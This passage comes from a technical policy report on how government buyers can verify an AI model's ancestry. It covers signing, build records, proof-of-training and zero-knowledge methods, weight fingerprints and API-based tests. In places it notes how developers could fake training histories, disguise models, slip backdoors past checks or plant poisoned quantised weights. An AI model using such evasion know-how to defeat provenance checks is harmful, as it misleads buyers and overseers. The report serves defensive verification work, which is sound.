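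The buyer still has to know whose key it is. An employee of the company can log in to Sigstore, a free signing service, with a work account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to that account and adds an entry to a public log.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the contractor in Virginia checks the model by giving the tool the folder, the signature, the signer identity the contractor expects and the login provider that vouches for that identity. The tool recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Changing a single weight would make the check fail. The contractor should take the expected identity from its contract, because a forger who controls a download page can post a false model and a false identity there.

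A valid signature proves that the file came from whoever controls the account used to sign it and that nobody has changed the file since. This is useful because, as Google (2025) points out, nobody can spot tampering by reading a model's weights. But the signature doesn't prove anything about how the signer made the file. A company could download DeepSeek's weights, rename them and sign them, and the signature would be valid. The signature would make it harder for the company to deny later that it had supplied the file, which could help an investigator.

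A signature also no longer matches once someone modifies the model. FormClerk's signature doesn't match FormClerk-small, because quantisation produced a different file. The volunteer who quantised it could sign the new file under any account. Sharif's draft proposal for an internet standard would have developers sign quantised weights as well as the full-precision ones. The draft cites research in which attackers planted malicious weights in quantised models that passed standard security checks, succeeding 88.7% of the time. To avoid depending on the volunteer, the contractor could download the signed FormClerk and do the quantisation itself.

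NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. The signature shows that NVIDIA published a file, but not who trained the model. HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle site is also adopting the same signing standard, though HiddenLayer helped build the standard and has an interest in reporting its adoption. Signing is optional for people who upload files to Hugging Face.

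### Signing a record of the build

A developer can also sign a description of how it made the file. Software engineers have a common format for this, in-toto, in which a signed statement identifies a file by its hash and lists claims about it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the signing project's discussion page, ralphbean notes that a model's signature, bill of materials and build record can all take this form. The build record would follow SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was made.

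A build record for FormClerk would contain the hashes of the finished model, the training program, the collection of forms and letters, and Larch. With a similar record for FormClerk-small, an agency could trace the document assistant's model back to Larch by matching hashes, even if somebody had renamed the models.

The record's value depends on who creates it. If the fine-tuning company writes and signs the record itself, it is a self-attestation, however advanced the cryptography. If a cloud training service creates the record automatically and signs it with a key its customers can't use, the company would need the service's help to falsify it. The company could still disguise what it uploads. Changing one weight in a DeepSeek model before training would give the file a hash that matches nothing DeepSeek has published. The record would then show a starting file of unknown origin, so the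 agency would at least know to ask about it.

Tools for proving how a model was made are less mature than tools for signing files. According to *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, OpenSSF aims to support signed provenance records in future releases of its library.

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust whoever runs the computer. Some processors can run a program in a protected environment that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. As the program loads, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key inside the chip. If that program then hashes the starting weights, the data and the result, the agency has evidence that a known program turned those inputs into that model. This method is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that it requires trusting the chip's maker and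 the design of the protected environment. It also doesn't show where the input files came from.

Running a whole training job inside such an environment may be impractical, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking only a sample. The system divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers and some of the training steps, and saves the values that pass between blocks. An auditor later picks some blocks, and the protected environment recalculates them. Because each block's output is the next block's input, a false block must match its neighbours as well as its own recalculation to pass the audit.

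According to Xia and colleagues, this adds 11% to 36% to the cost of training. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. A run with 100,000 examples would therefore need about 9 to 15 terabytes. A company could afford to store that much for one product but might not want to do so for every experiment.

### Repeating parts of the training

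In 2021 researchers proposed proof-of-learning as a way to settle who owns a model. A developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. A checker restarts the training from one checkpoint and sees whether it arrives close to the next. Because repeated training never gives exactly the same weights, the checker has to allow some error. If the developer's checkpoints are *A* and *B*, and the checker gets from *A* to *B′*, the error is

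*E* = *d*(*B′*, *B*) ÷ ½(*d*(*A*, *B*) + *d*(*A*, *B′*)),

where *d* is the distance between two sets of weights. In other words, the checker compares the gap between the two results with how far the model moved during that stretch of training.

Other researchers soon found ways to fake a training record. A developer could choose a supposedly random starting point close to the finished model, or construct training data that pushed the weights towards it. Either method would suit a company that has downloaded somebody else's model, since it already has the finished weights and needs only a training history to match.

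Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close these gaps with a method they call proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. The developer calculates a hash from the whole dataset and a short random number. The hash determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the data, so changing one word of the data would change both.
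2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
3. The checker receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The checker recalculates the starting weights and rejects the record if they differ from the developer's.
5. For each stretch between checkpoints, the checker samples about 1% of the data and measures how well the model predicts it before and after. Models temporarily fit the text they have just seen, so the improvement should be greatest for the data from that stretch.
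6. The checker repeats the training for any stretch that looks suspicious, for example because the weights moved unusually far, and for a few chosen at random.

The fourth step matters for lineage because a model that secretly began as a copy of DeepSeek's would not have the starting weights that the hash requires. A company could try to get round this by starting with the required weights and switching to the downloaded model partway through training. Choi and colleagues simulated such a switch by joining two separate training runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data used before it. Smoothing the jump with invented checkpoints didn't hide the switch, because those checkpoints showed no sign of having learned from the data.

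Choi and colleagues estimate that the check takes as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The fifth step needs four sets of predictions, each on 1% of the data, and a prediction takes about a third of the computation of a training step. The main experiment divided the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters into 18 stretches, and each stretch the checker repeated would add another 5.6%. The team also tested the memory effect on three Pythia models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data.

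The method can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches of training, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant one. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data isn't known in advance, so it could not have covered the last stage of Composer 2's training. The checker also sees the developer's data, code and weights, which few commercial developers would give to a government office without strong guarantees of secrecy.

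In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) do most of the checking during training. At every update to the weights, their software hashes the batch of data and calculates short fingerprints of the model before and after. It signs this record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in the main tests, and compares the results. A buyer's checker begins with the starting weights, follows the chain and confirms that the last fingerprint matches the finished model. The agency could therefore compare the starting weights with Larch's published file.

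On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. When it checked 1% of updates, it almost always detected false data in the amounts that poisoning attacks have needed, but in those tests the false data was spread evenly over the training. If a developer falsifies *k* updates and the software repeats each with a probability of 1%, the chance that it misses them all is about 0.99 to the power *k*. That is less than 1% for 500 false updates, but about 90% for ten. A developer who could fit its poisoned documents into ten updates would usually escape detection unless the buyer insisted on checking a larger share of updates.

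The practical version also depends on keeping the signing program's code secret from the developer, even though the program runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot extract this code or forge the program's behaviour. This seems reasonable for their main purpose, helping scientists trust one another's results, but a company with a large defence contract at stake would have more reason to spend months reverse-engineering the program.

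Other recent designs limit what a developer can change later. In *OVIG* (2026), the model's owner commits to the starting model, dataset and training rules before training begins by publishing their hashes, and a committee then repeats parts of the run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of its checkpoints before anyone can know which parts of the training run the checker will repeat, because a random number generated afterwards determines the choice. Fixing the starting model in advance is particularly useful for provenance, because the developer can't name a more acceptable base model when a customer asks.

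### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing its secret numbers. The developer first makes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to specific weights without disclosing them, and then proves that each training operation was correct. The checker doesn't need the training data or a protected chip.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning with an adapter. At each training step, the system proves that the developer correctly calculated the model's prediction and how much each adapter weight contributed to the error, then adjusted the adapter as declared. On models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less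 than four seconds.

At the slowest of those proving speeds, proving 10,000 single-example steps would take about 29 days, not counting the commitments. Xia and colleagues found in their own measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model that proving a step took roughly 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but that figure is hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the paper's model size as unreported.

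Proofs of full training, in which every weight can change, have covered only much smaller networks. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), an early system, took less than a second to prove each update to a network with 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues report in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that Kaizen, a later system that also combines the proofs from many updates, took 882 seconds per update on an image-recognition network of about the same size. Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

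Liang and colleagues handle models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving what score a finished model gets on a set of texts, rather than how it was made. An auditor picks the texts after the developer has committed to the weights. Liang and colleagues call this a "proof of training" but warn that it does not guarantee provenance. A contracting officer who saw only the name could easily assume that it does.

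A proof that hides the base model's weights also hides which model they belong to, unless the company shows that its cryptographic commitment to them matches a published file. An agency that wants to know a model's lineage would therefore have to ask the company to disclose the base model as well as provide the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof does not hide the training procedure, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

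| Method | Reported cost | Size of model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | From 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches | 124 million parameters in the main experiment; memory test on up to 1 billion |
| Training witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion |
| Sampled blocks in protected hardware | 11% to 36% more training cost, across several models | Models tested include one of 14 billion; fine-tuning only |
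| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | About 5,000 to 11,000 times the plain step, measured at 7 billion | Up to 13 billion, adapter only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | From under a second to 882 seconds per update | About 10 million |

### What a buyer can ask for now

All these methods need records from the time of training. They can't establish how the foreign laboratory made Larch if it kept none, and a history written afterwards deserves little trust. Choi and colleagues note that a developer can fake one by declaring the finished weights to be the starting point. The same difficulty applies to the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models that companies have already downloaded. For these, a buyer has to look for traces of ancestry in the weights or the model's answers.

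The methods also need the developer's cooperation. The laboratory has no contract with anyone in the assistant's supply chain and little reason to show its training data to a foreign government. The fine-tuning company wants the contractor's business, so the contractor can ask it for more evidence.

An agency could reasonably require every model file to be signed by an identity named in the contract, and the signature to be checked at delivery and after each update. It could also require a signed build record with the hashes of the base model, the fine-tuning data and the resulting model. Existing tools can produce the signatures, and a competent engineer could assemble the build record even before the signing library supports it. Neither requirement would make the company publish anything secret.

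For sensitive uses, the agency could ask the company to keep its data, code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints, and to let an independent tester repeat the work. Fine-tuning on a collection of government forms is short enough that the tester could repeat all of it. Starting from Larch, the tester would finish very close to FormClerk if the company told the truth, and somewhere else if the company had really started with a DeepSeek model. A close match would be good evidence that FormClerk descends from Larch, and the check would bring the total to perhaps twice the cost of a cheap training run.

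Repeating the training would not reveal who wrote the training data. If the company had used DeepSeek to write example answers to the forms, the tester could repeat the training perfectly without discovering this, because a hash identifies a text but not its author. The agency would have to ask the company whether another model wrote any of the data, and would mostly have to trust the answer.

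## Can a model's weights reveal its ancestry?

If the fine-tuning company kept no training records, or the agency doesn't trust them, the agency can still compare FormClerk's weights with those of models it might descend from, such as Larch or one of DeepSeek's. The comparison often gives a clear answer, because ordinary fine-tuning rarely erases what a model inherits from its parent.

### Why descent leaves a trace

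A developer who trains a model from scratch begins by filling most of its weights with random numbers, which training then gradually adjusts. A language model has many layers, each with thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that respond to patterns in the text. The initial random numbers largely determine which unit responds to which pattern. Suppose, to simplify, that unit 17 in one layer of Larch responds to dates. In a model that began from different random numbers, unit 17 might respond to French verbs, and the unit for dates, if there is one, could be anywhere in the layer.

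Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes each of them only slightly. Unit 17 responds to dates in Larch, so it probably still does in FormClerk, which was fine-tuned from Larch. If a tester compares the two models unit by unit, units in the same position match. They don't match in two models trained independently, even if those models share a design and learned from the same text.

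Weights that don't start at random reveal much less about a model's ancestry. On 1 January 2026 the head of a South Korean start-up claimed that Solar Open 100B, from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Upstage was one of five teams in a programme to develop independent Korean models, and the first elimination was due that month, Digital Today reports. According to KoreaTechDesk, the claim relied on a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a layer. Developers usually set these parameters to 1 before training, so they can look alike in unrelated models. *solar vs glm*, a published comparison of the two models, concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't establish whether one was derived from the other.

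### The independence test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of lining up two models' units into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the tester tries to disprove, is that the models began from independent random weights.

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping units 17 and 400 in Larch, along with all their connections, would not change Larch's answers. The swapped order was just as likely at the start, because the developer drew every unit's weights in the same random way. Ordinary training applies the same rule to every unit, so training from the swapped start would have produced the swapped Larch.

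Let *W* be the random starting weights, *A* the training procedure and π a reordering of the units. Training treats the units alike, so π(*A*(*W*)) = *A*(π(*W*)). Since π(*W*) is exactly as likely as *W*, the reordered model π(*A*(*W*)) is as likely as the real one, *A*(*W*). A tester can therefore create equally likely versions of Larch by shuffling its units, without training another model.

To test whether FormClerk is independent of Larch, the tester would:

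1. Measure how similar Larch's weights are to FormClerk's.
2. Make *T* copies of Larch, each with its units in a new random order, and measure how similar each copy is to FormClerk.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to FormClerk as the real Larch is. Call this number *K*.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *K*) ÷ (*T* + 1).

If FormClerk is unrelated to Larch, it is no more likely to resemble the real order than a shuffled one. The real Larch is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the *T* + 1 versions, so its chance of ranking first is 1 in *T* + 1.

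Suppose the tester makes 99 copies and none is as similar to FormClerk as the real Larch. Then *p* = (1 + 0) ÷ 100 = 0.01. If the models were unrelated, a result this strong would occur about 1 time in 100. If 36 copies were at least as similar, *p* would be 0.37, which is no evidence of a relationship. In one test with 99 copies, Zhu and colleagues obtained 0.01 for Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2. They obtained 0.26 for Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which has the same design but was trained separately.

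A *p* of 0.01 is weak evidence if an agency checks many models. Comparing a product with 100 unrelated candidates would produce about one false match. More copies would lower *p*, but reaching one in a million would take 999,999 of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check how closely the pairing follows the original order. For independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle. Statisticians already know how random shuffles behave, so the tester needs no copies. When the team combined the results from all the layers, related models gave *p* values below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

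The team tried the tests on 21 open-weight models with the same design as Llama's 7-billion-parameter version. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all of them. A version of the test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method but with different random starting weights and data orders. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many tests.

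The *p*-values are exact only if the random start and the training treat all the units in a layer alike. This is true of most language models, but would not be if, for example, a developer trained each unit at a different speed according to its position. The assumption needs to hold only for the model that the tester shuffles. A tester who shuffles Larch and knows how the laboratory trained it can therefore rely on a low *p* without trusting the company that made FormClerk. A high *p* is less reliable, because somebody could have rearranged FormClerk's units after fine-tuning it. This version of the test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

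### When the architecture has changed

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models that someone has rearranged or rebuilt. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together to keep the model working properly. The tester runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by the gate results and once by the up results. If the models are related, the two pairings agree even if someone has moved the units, whereas pairings from independent models match only by chance.

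There is no proof that this test's results are exact *p*-values, but they behaved like *p*-values for the 141 independent pairs, spreading almost evenly between 0 and 1. For every related pair, they were again below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The test still detected Vicuna's link to Llama 2 after the team retrained individual layers of Vicuna from scratch.

The second test can also trace parts of a model. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the researchers could match layers of the smaller model to the layers they came from. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably shares some components with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, although the two have different architectures. An agency could use the test to check whether a supplier had built a new design around parts of a banned model.

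Neither test distinguishes a parent from a child or a sibling. If FormClerk matched a DeepSeek model, one could descend from the other, or both could descend from a third model. The agency would need other evidence, such as release dates, to determine which.

### Later fingerprints

A fingerprint is a measurable feature that a model's descendants tend to keep and unrelated models lack. Most fingerprinting methods produce a similarity score instead of an exact *p*-value, so a tester must know how similar unrelated models usually are. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) estimates this by comparing about 2,500 pairs of untrained models. Pairs of unrelated trained models may be a fairer comparison, because separate developers often train their models on much of the same text.

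*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reduces a model to 4,096 numbers that describe the weights in its first eight layers. It uses singular values and eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs and don't change under several kinds of rearrangement. The tester adds up the differences between two models' numbers and treats a total below 24 as a sign of descent. This rule was right 99.6% of the time on a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages. That figure is somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose 24 partly for its accuracy on the same benchmark, but any cut-off from 22 to 26 would have been over 99% accurate.

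*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' activations, the values that a model's hidden units take as it processes text. Its method, Functional Network Fingerprint, borrows a technique from brain imaging. The researchers run both models on the same passages, sort each model's units into 64 groups whose members tend to be active together, and look for groups whose activity rises and falls in step across the two models. The score is the highest correlation between a group in one model and a group in the other. Because the method compares patterns of activity instead of individual weights, it works on models of different sizes.

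In *TokenPrint* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen compare models' likely next tokens. They give each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and list its 20 most likely next tokens shortly before the final layer. The score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 11 tokens would score 11 ÷ 29, or 0.38.

The table gives scores from each method's main comparisons.

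| Method | What the score means | Models with inherited weights | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Distance, so lower is closer | Up to 23.3 | 34.5 or more |
| Functional Network Fingerprint | Correlation, so higher is closer | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| TokenPrint | Overlap, so higher is closer | 0.39 on average | 0.22 on average |

SELF leaves the widest gap, although its highest score for a descendant, a heavily pruned Llama 2, is just under the cut-off. The gap for the Functional Network Fingerprint is smaller, and some pairs of models from the same developer fall inside the range for descendants. The 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 against each other, a higher score than one pruned copy of Llama 2 got against its original. A score of 0.54 could therefore mean that someone copied weights, or only that one developer used the same recipe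 twice.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) treats models from the same series as a separate category. Its method compares two models by measuring the overall size of the weights in each layer and how that size rises and falls from layer to layer. Across more than 110 pairs, the method separated unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a common base more clearly than three earlier methods. The same-series category could be useful to an official who only needs to know which company's methods produced a model.

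TokenPrint's average scores for related and apparently unrelated models are close together. They correspond to 20-token lists that share about 11 tokens for a fine-tuned model and its base, and about seven for models with no known relationship. Three models that shared no weights but were trained on identical data scored higher than either average, at 0.48. Some individual pairs are misleading too. One DeepSeek model scored 0.29 against its base, while GPT-2 and OPT, which come from different companies, scored 0.40.

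Wu and colleagues also tested whether TokenPrint could find the base of five DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own R1. For each distillation, they ranked 33 candidates by score. The true base came first once and second four times. Two of the four models that beat the true base were tuned versions of that base, and the other two were another R1 distillation and a newer Qwen model. TokenPrint can thus narrow a search to a few relatives, but Wu and colleagues warn against using it as proof on its own. SELF measured distances of only 3.4 to 4.8 between three of the same distillations and their true bases, which suggests that a tester who has the weights should compare them directly.

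### Heavy training, merging and distillation

Further training slowly weakens the trace of a model's ancestry. Llemma, a mathematics model, is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Zhu and colleagues still detected the relationship, with a *p* below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Under SELF, Llemma's distance from Llama 2 was 12.7, compared with 0.8 for Meta's lightly tuned chat version. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had long further training on code, reached 21.0, not far below the cut-off.

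It is unclear whether these methods would work on a model like Composer 2. Cursor says the training it added to the Kimi base used about three times as much compute as training the base did. Relative to the base, that is about eight times as much further training as Llemma had, if tokens and compute are roughly comparable. Traces of the base model may well survive, but a tester should test the method on models with a similar history before relying on a negative result.

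Merging is easier to analyse because it is mostly simple arithmetic. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.40 in the other and 0.26 in the merged model. A mixture of 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second would explain it. One weight proves little, but if the same proportions fit hundreds of thousands of weights, they are very probably the ones used in the merge. *modelDNA* describes a tool that works this way. For one merged model, whose maker had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

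The tester has to supply the list of possible parents, however. When the researchers left out a model's true parent, the tool gave 44% of the credit to a grandparent. Tests can also miss a very small contribution. SELF and two older methods all missed a merged model that contained only a little of TinyLlama, a small open model. If a law banned any trace of DeepSeek's weights, a supplier could break it without a test revealing it.

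Distillation copies no weights, so these tests can't detect it when the student starts from fresh random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) checked this by training small students from fresh weights to imitate other models. On their weight-based measure, every true descendant scored higher than every student or other unrelated model. FuseLLM, which Zhang and colleagues examined, started from Llama 2's weights and learned from the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its distance from Llama 2 was 0.4, while its distances from the other two were 56.5 and 44.6, well within the range for unrelated models.

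The DeepSeek-R1 distillations would complicate enforcement of section 1532. A weight comparison would correctly trace the version based on Llama 3.1 to Meta, an American company. But DeepSeek did the later training and published the result, so the law's ban on AI "developed by" DeepSeek very probably covers it. If a company renamed this model and sold it, the model could pass a test of where its weights originated despite being banned. The tester would have to compare the model with DeepSeek's published distillations as well as its main models.

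A supplier might also disguise a model. Zhu and colleagues' second test and SELF withstand several known disguises, but *modelDNA* warns that researchers have defeated fingerprints that others had thought robust. A match is therefore much stronger evidence of shared ancestry than the lack of one is of separate ancestry. An unexplained match with a banned model would surely give a contracting officer reason to question a supplier's representation.

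### Who can hold both sets of weights?

All the methods based on weights or activations require someone to have access to both models. This is fairly easy for the document assistant, because the foreign laboratory published Larch, DeepSeek's models are also public, and the contractor has a copy of FormClerk-small on its rented server. The comparison can still work when a model has been quantised. The *modelDNA* tool compared a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model with the full-precision original and found a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. In tests on 13 models with well-documented parents, it identified the right parent every time, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These tests were small, but they suggest that an agency could screen ordinary products cheaply.

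A model's ancestry is harder to check when its developer keeps the weights secret. Anysphere would be reluctant to send Composer 2 to every agency that buys Cursor, because a leaked copy would give competitors the company's most valuable work. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted verifier would get access to both models for the length of an investigation. The verifier could be a government laboratory or an independent testing company.

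A government laboratory could hold confidential weights under official security rules and inspect them for every agency, so each supplier would go through one inspection instead of dozens. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious candidate, though some suppliers might doubt its neutrality because of its political assignment to evaluate Chinese models. An independent company might seem more impartial, but it would have a reason to please suppliers if they chose and paid it.

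A dispute in China shows why neutral testing matters. In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei's laboratory said it had developed and trained the model independently. *modelDNA* reports that the online repository for HonestAGI's analysis later went offline and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

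An inspector should publish the method, the cut-off and the scores of unrelated models before testing a supplier. For methods that need text, the inspector should also choose the passages in advance, so that an accuser cannot pick ones that make an innocent supplier look guilty. Zhang and colleagues tested REEF, an older activation-based method, on Llama 2 and an unrelated Mistral model. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.68 when they changed only the passages.

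The inspector may not need to take the weights away. A supplier could run the inspector's program on its own servers and hand over only the resulting fingerprint, which is just 4,096 numbers in SELF and a file of about 1.5 megabytes in *modelDNA*. The inspector would have to check the model file's hash or use hardware attestation to confirm that the program had read the file customers use and not some other model. The supplier would also have to repeat the inspection whenever it replaced the model.

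An agency would need to put the right to inspect a model's weights into the contract. GSA's clause lets the government test a model's behaviour, but that is not the same as access to its weights. If the contract doesn't grant that access and the supplier refuses it, the agency can examine only the model's answers.

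## Can ancestry be tested when the buyer has only an API?

An agency that can't see a model's weights can still send the model text and study its responses. Agency staff use the document assistant through a web page, where the contractor's search tool and standing instructions affect every answer. Testers would do better with direct access to the model's API, which the contract would have to grant.

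### What an outsider can measure

Every language model API returns text. Some also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the endpoints (service addresses) reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned these probabilities.

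Many APIs also report how many tokens each request contained. These counts can hint at ancestry because related models often split text into tokens in the same way. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sent 30 texts to pairs of services and checked whether their counts always differed by the same amount. The method correctly separated related models from unrelated ones in all 12 pairs used to set the cut-off. Of 12 new pairs, six could not be tested because of request limits, missing counts or account restrictions. The other six included four related pairs, and the method missed two of them, one of which consisted of two versions of DeepSeek V4. The experiment was small, but it shows that a method can work perfectly on the models used to develop it and still fail on others.

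According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), methods that use only a model's outputs are generally less reliable than those that use its weights, because outputs vary more. The best output-only methods are still much better than token counts.

### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most rigorous method. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the older writing remain. Similarly, training a language model on later text partly overwrites what it learned from earlier text. The model therefore predicts passages from late in its training slightly better than passages from the beginning. Its descendants tend to keep this pattern, which a separately trained model should not show.

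To test whether FormClerk descends from Larch, the tester would:

1. Obtain Larch's training text and the order in which Larch saw it. The laboratory must have shuffled the text at random, as most developers do.
2. Choose a random sample of passages and note each one's position in that order.
3. Measure the probability that FormClerk gives to each passage.
4. Divide it by the probability that an unrelated model gives to the same passage, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
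5. Rank the passages by this ratio and by position, and calculate the correlation *ρ* between the two rankings.
6. Calculate the *p*-value, or how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high.

For *n* passages, the last step uses

*t* = *ρ* × √((*n* − 2) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)),

and a larger *t* means a smaller *p*. The correlations are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many passages. Suppose *ρ* is 0.02. With 1,000 passages, chance would produce a correlation that high about one time in four. With 100,000 passages, it would do so about one time in eight billion.

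The *p*-value is reliable whatever the text contains, because it depends only on the random shuffle. If two developers trained on identical text but shuffled it separately, the test would still treat their models as unrelated.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models fine-tuned from two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo. The base models had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants, the lowest *p* from up to three versions of the test was at most 10⁻⁸. For the 12 OLMo descendants, *p* was always below 10⁻⁴, and for nine of them it was below 10⁻¹³. The three weakest results came from small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a supplier who escaped detection that way would be selling a poor model.

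Long further training did not erase the pattern either. When the team compared a Pythia model about halfway through its training with the same model after twice as many steps, the link was still unmistakable (*p* of about 10⁻⁶⁶). The test also exposed a labelling error. Pythia's developers had documented one model as trained on deduplicated data, but its behaviour matched the order of the data with duplicates (*p* of about 10⁻⁶⁰).

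The test requires many queries. The paper's appendix lists samples of 100,000 passages for the Pythia models and 1 million to 5 million for the OLMo models, each 64 tokens long. (The main text gives these totals in tokens rather than passages, which would mean far fewer queries.) The team estimated that testing a commercial API would cost only $179 at the May 2025 price of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. But their calculation implies 56 million separate requests, which would take about 65 days at ten requests a second.

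The test can also work when an API returns only text. The tester asks the model to continue each passage and checks whether the next token is the one in the training data. One attempt at each of 3 million passages gave a *p* of 0.00016 for an unmodified OLMo model.

The problem is harder when the government receives only a model's output, such as a navy manual that an engineer drafted with DeepSeek. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to identify a model from its writing. Their test requires paying to repeat the last stretch of the base model's training with the same data in a different order. It then checks whether the original or one of the retrained copies assigns the text the highest probability. With 640 tokens from an OLMo model, the median *p* was about 0.001, but in a quarter of trials *p* was above 0.06, which is too weak to support an accusation.

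Every version of the test requires the base model's training data in the order the model saw it. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published theirs, but most commercial developers keep it secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. This would suit a developer who wanted to prove that someone had copied its model, but DeepSeek has little reason to help the Pentagon find products built on its weights. If DeepSeek supplied a false order, a tester could detect it because it would not match DeepSeek's published model, but the tester could not force DeepSeek to disclose the real order.

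### Fingerprints that need only the base model

A tester can study DeepSeek's published weights without DeepSeek's help and look for response patterns that its descendants are likely to keep. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create such patterns. For each of about 300 pairs of words, a computer searches for a prompt that makes the base model slightly more likely to answer with one word than the other. The tester sends these prompts to the suspect model and counts how many of the preferences match. A count well above what unrelated models score is a sign of descent.

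The team tested the method on five base models and 693 fine-tuned or quantised descendants. When the suspect model returned only text, the method detected between 81% and 98% of the descendants, depending on the base model and the kind of change. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Each check takes about 30,000 queries, because the tester has to repeat every prompt about 100 times to see which word the model produces most often.

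*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. The method is similar to how a teacher spots copied homework, because two students who make the same odd mistakes probably share a source. The tester starts with 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40 that the base model gets wrong. On each of these, the base model must strongly prefer one wrong answer and choose it in most orderings of the options, and that answer must differ from the one an unrelated model usually chooses. The suspect model then answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, for 160 answers in total.

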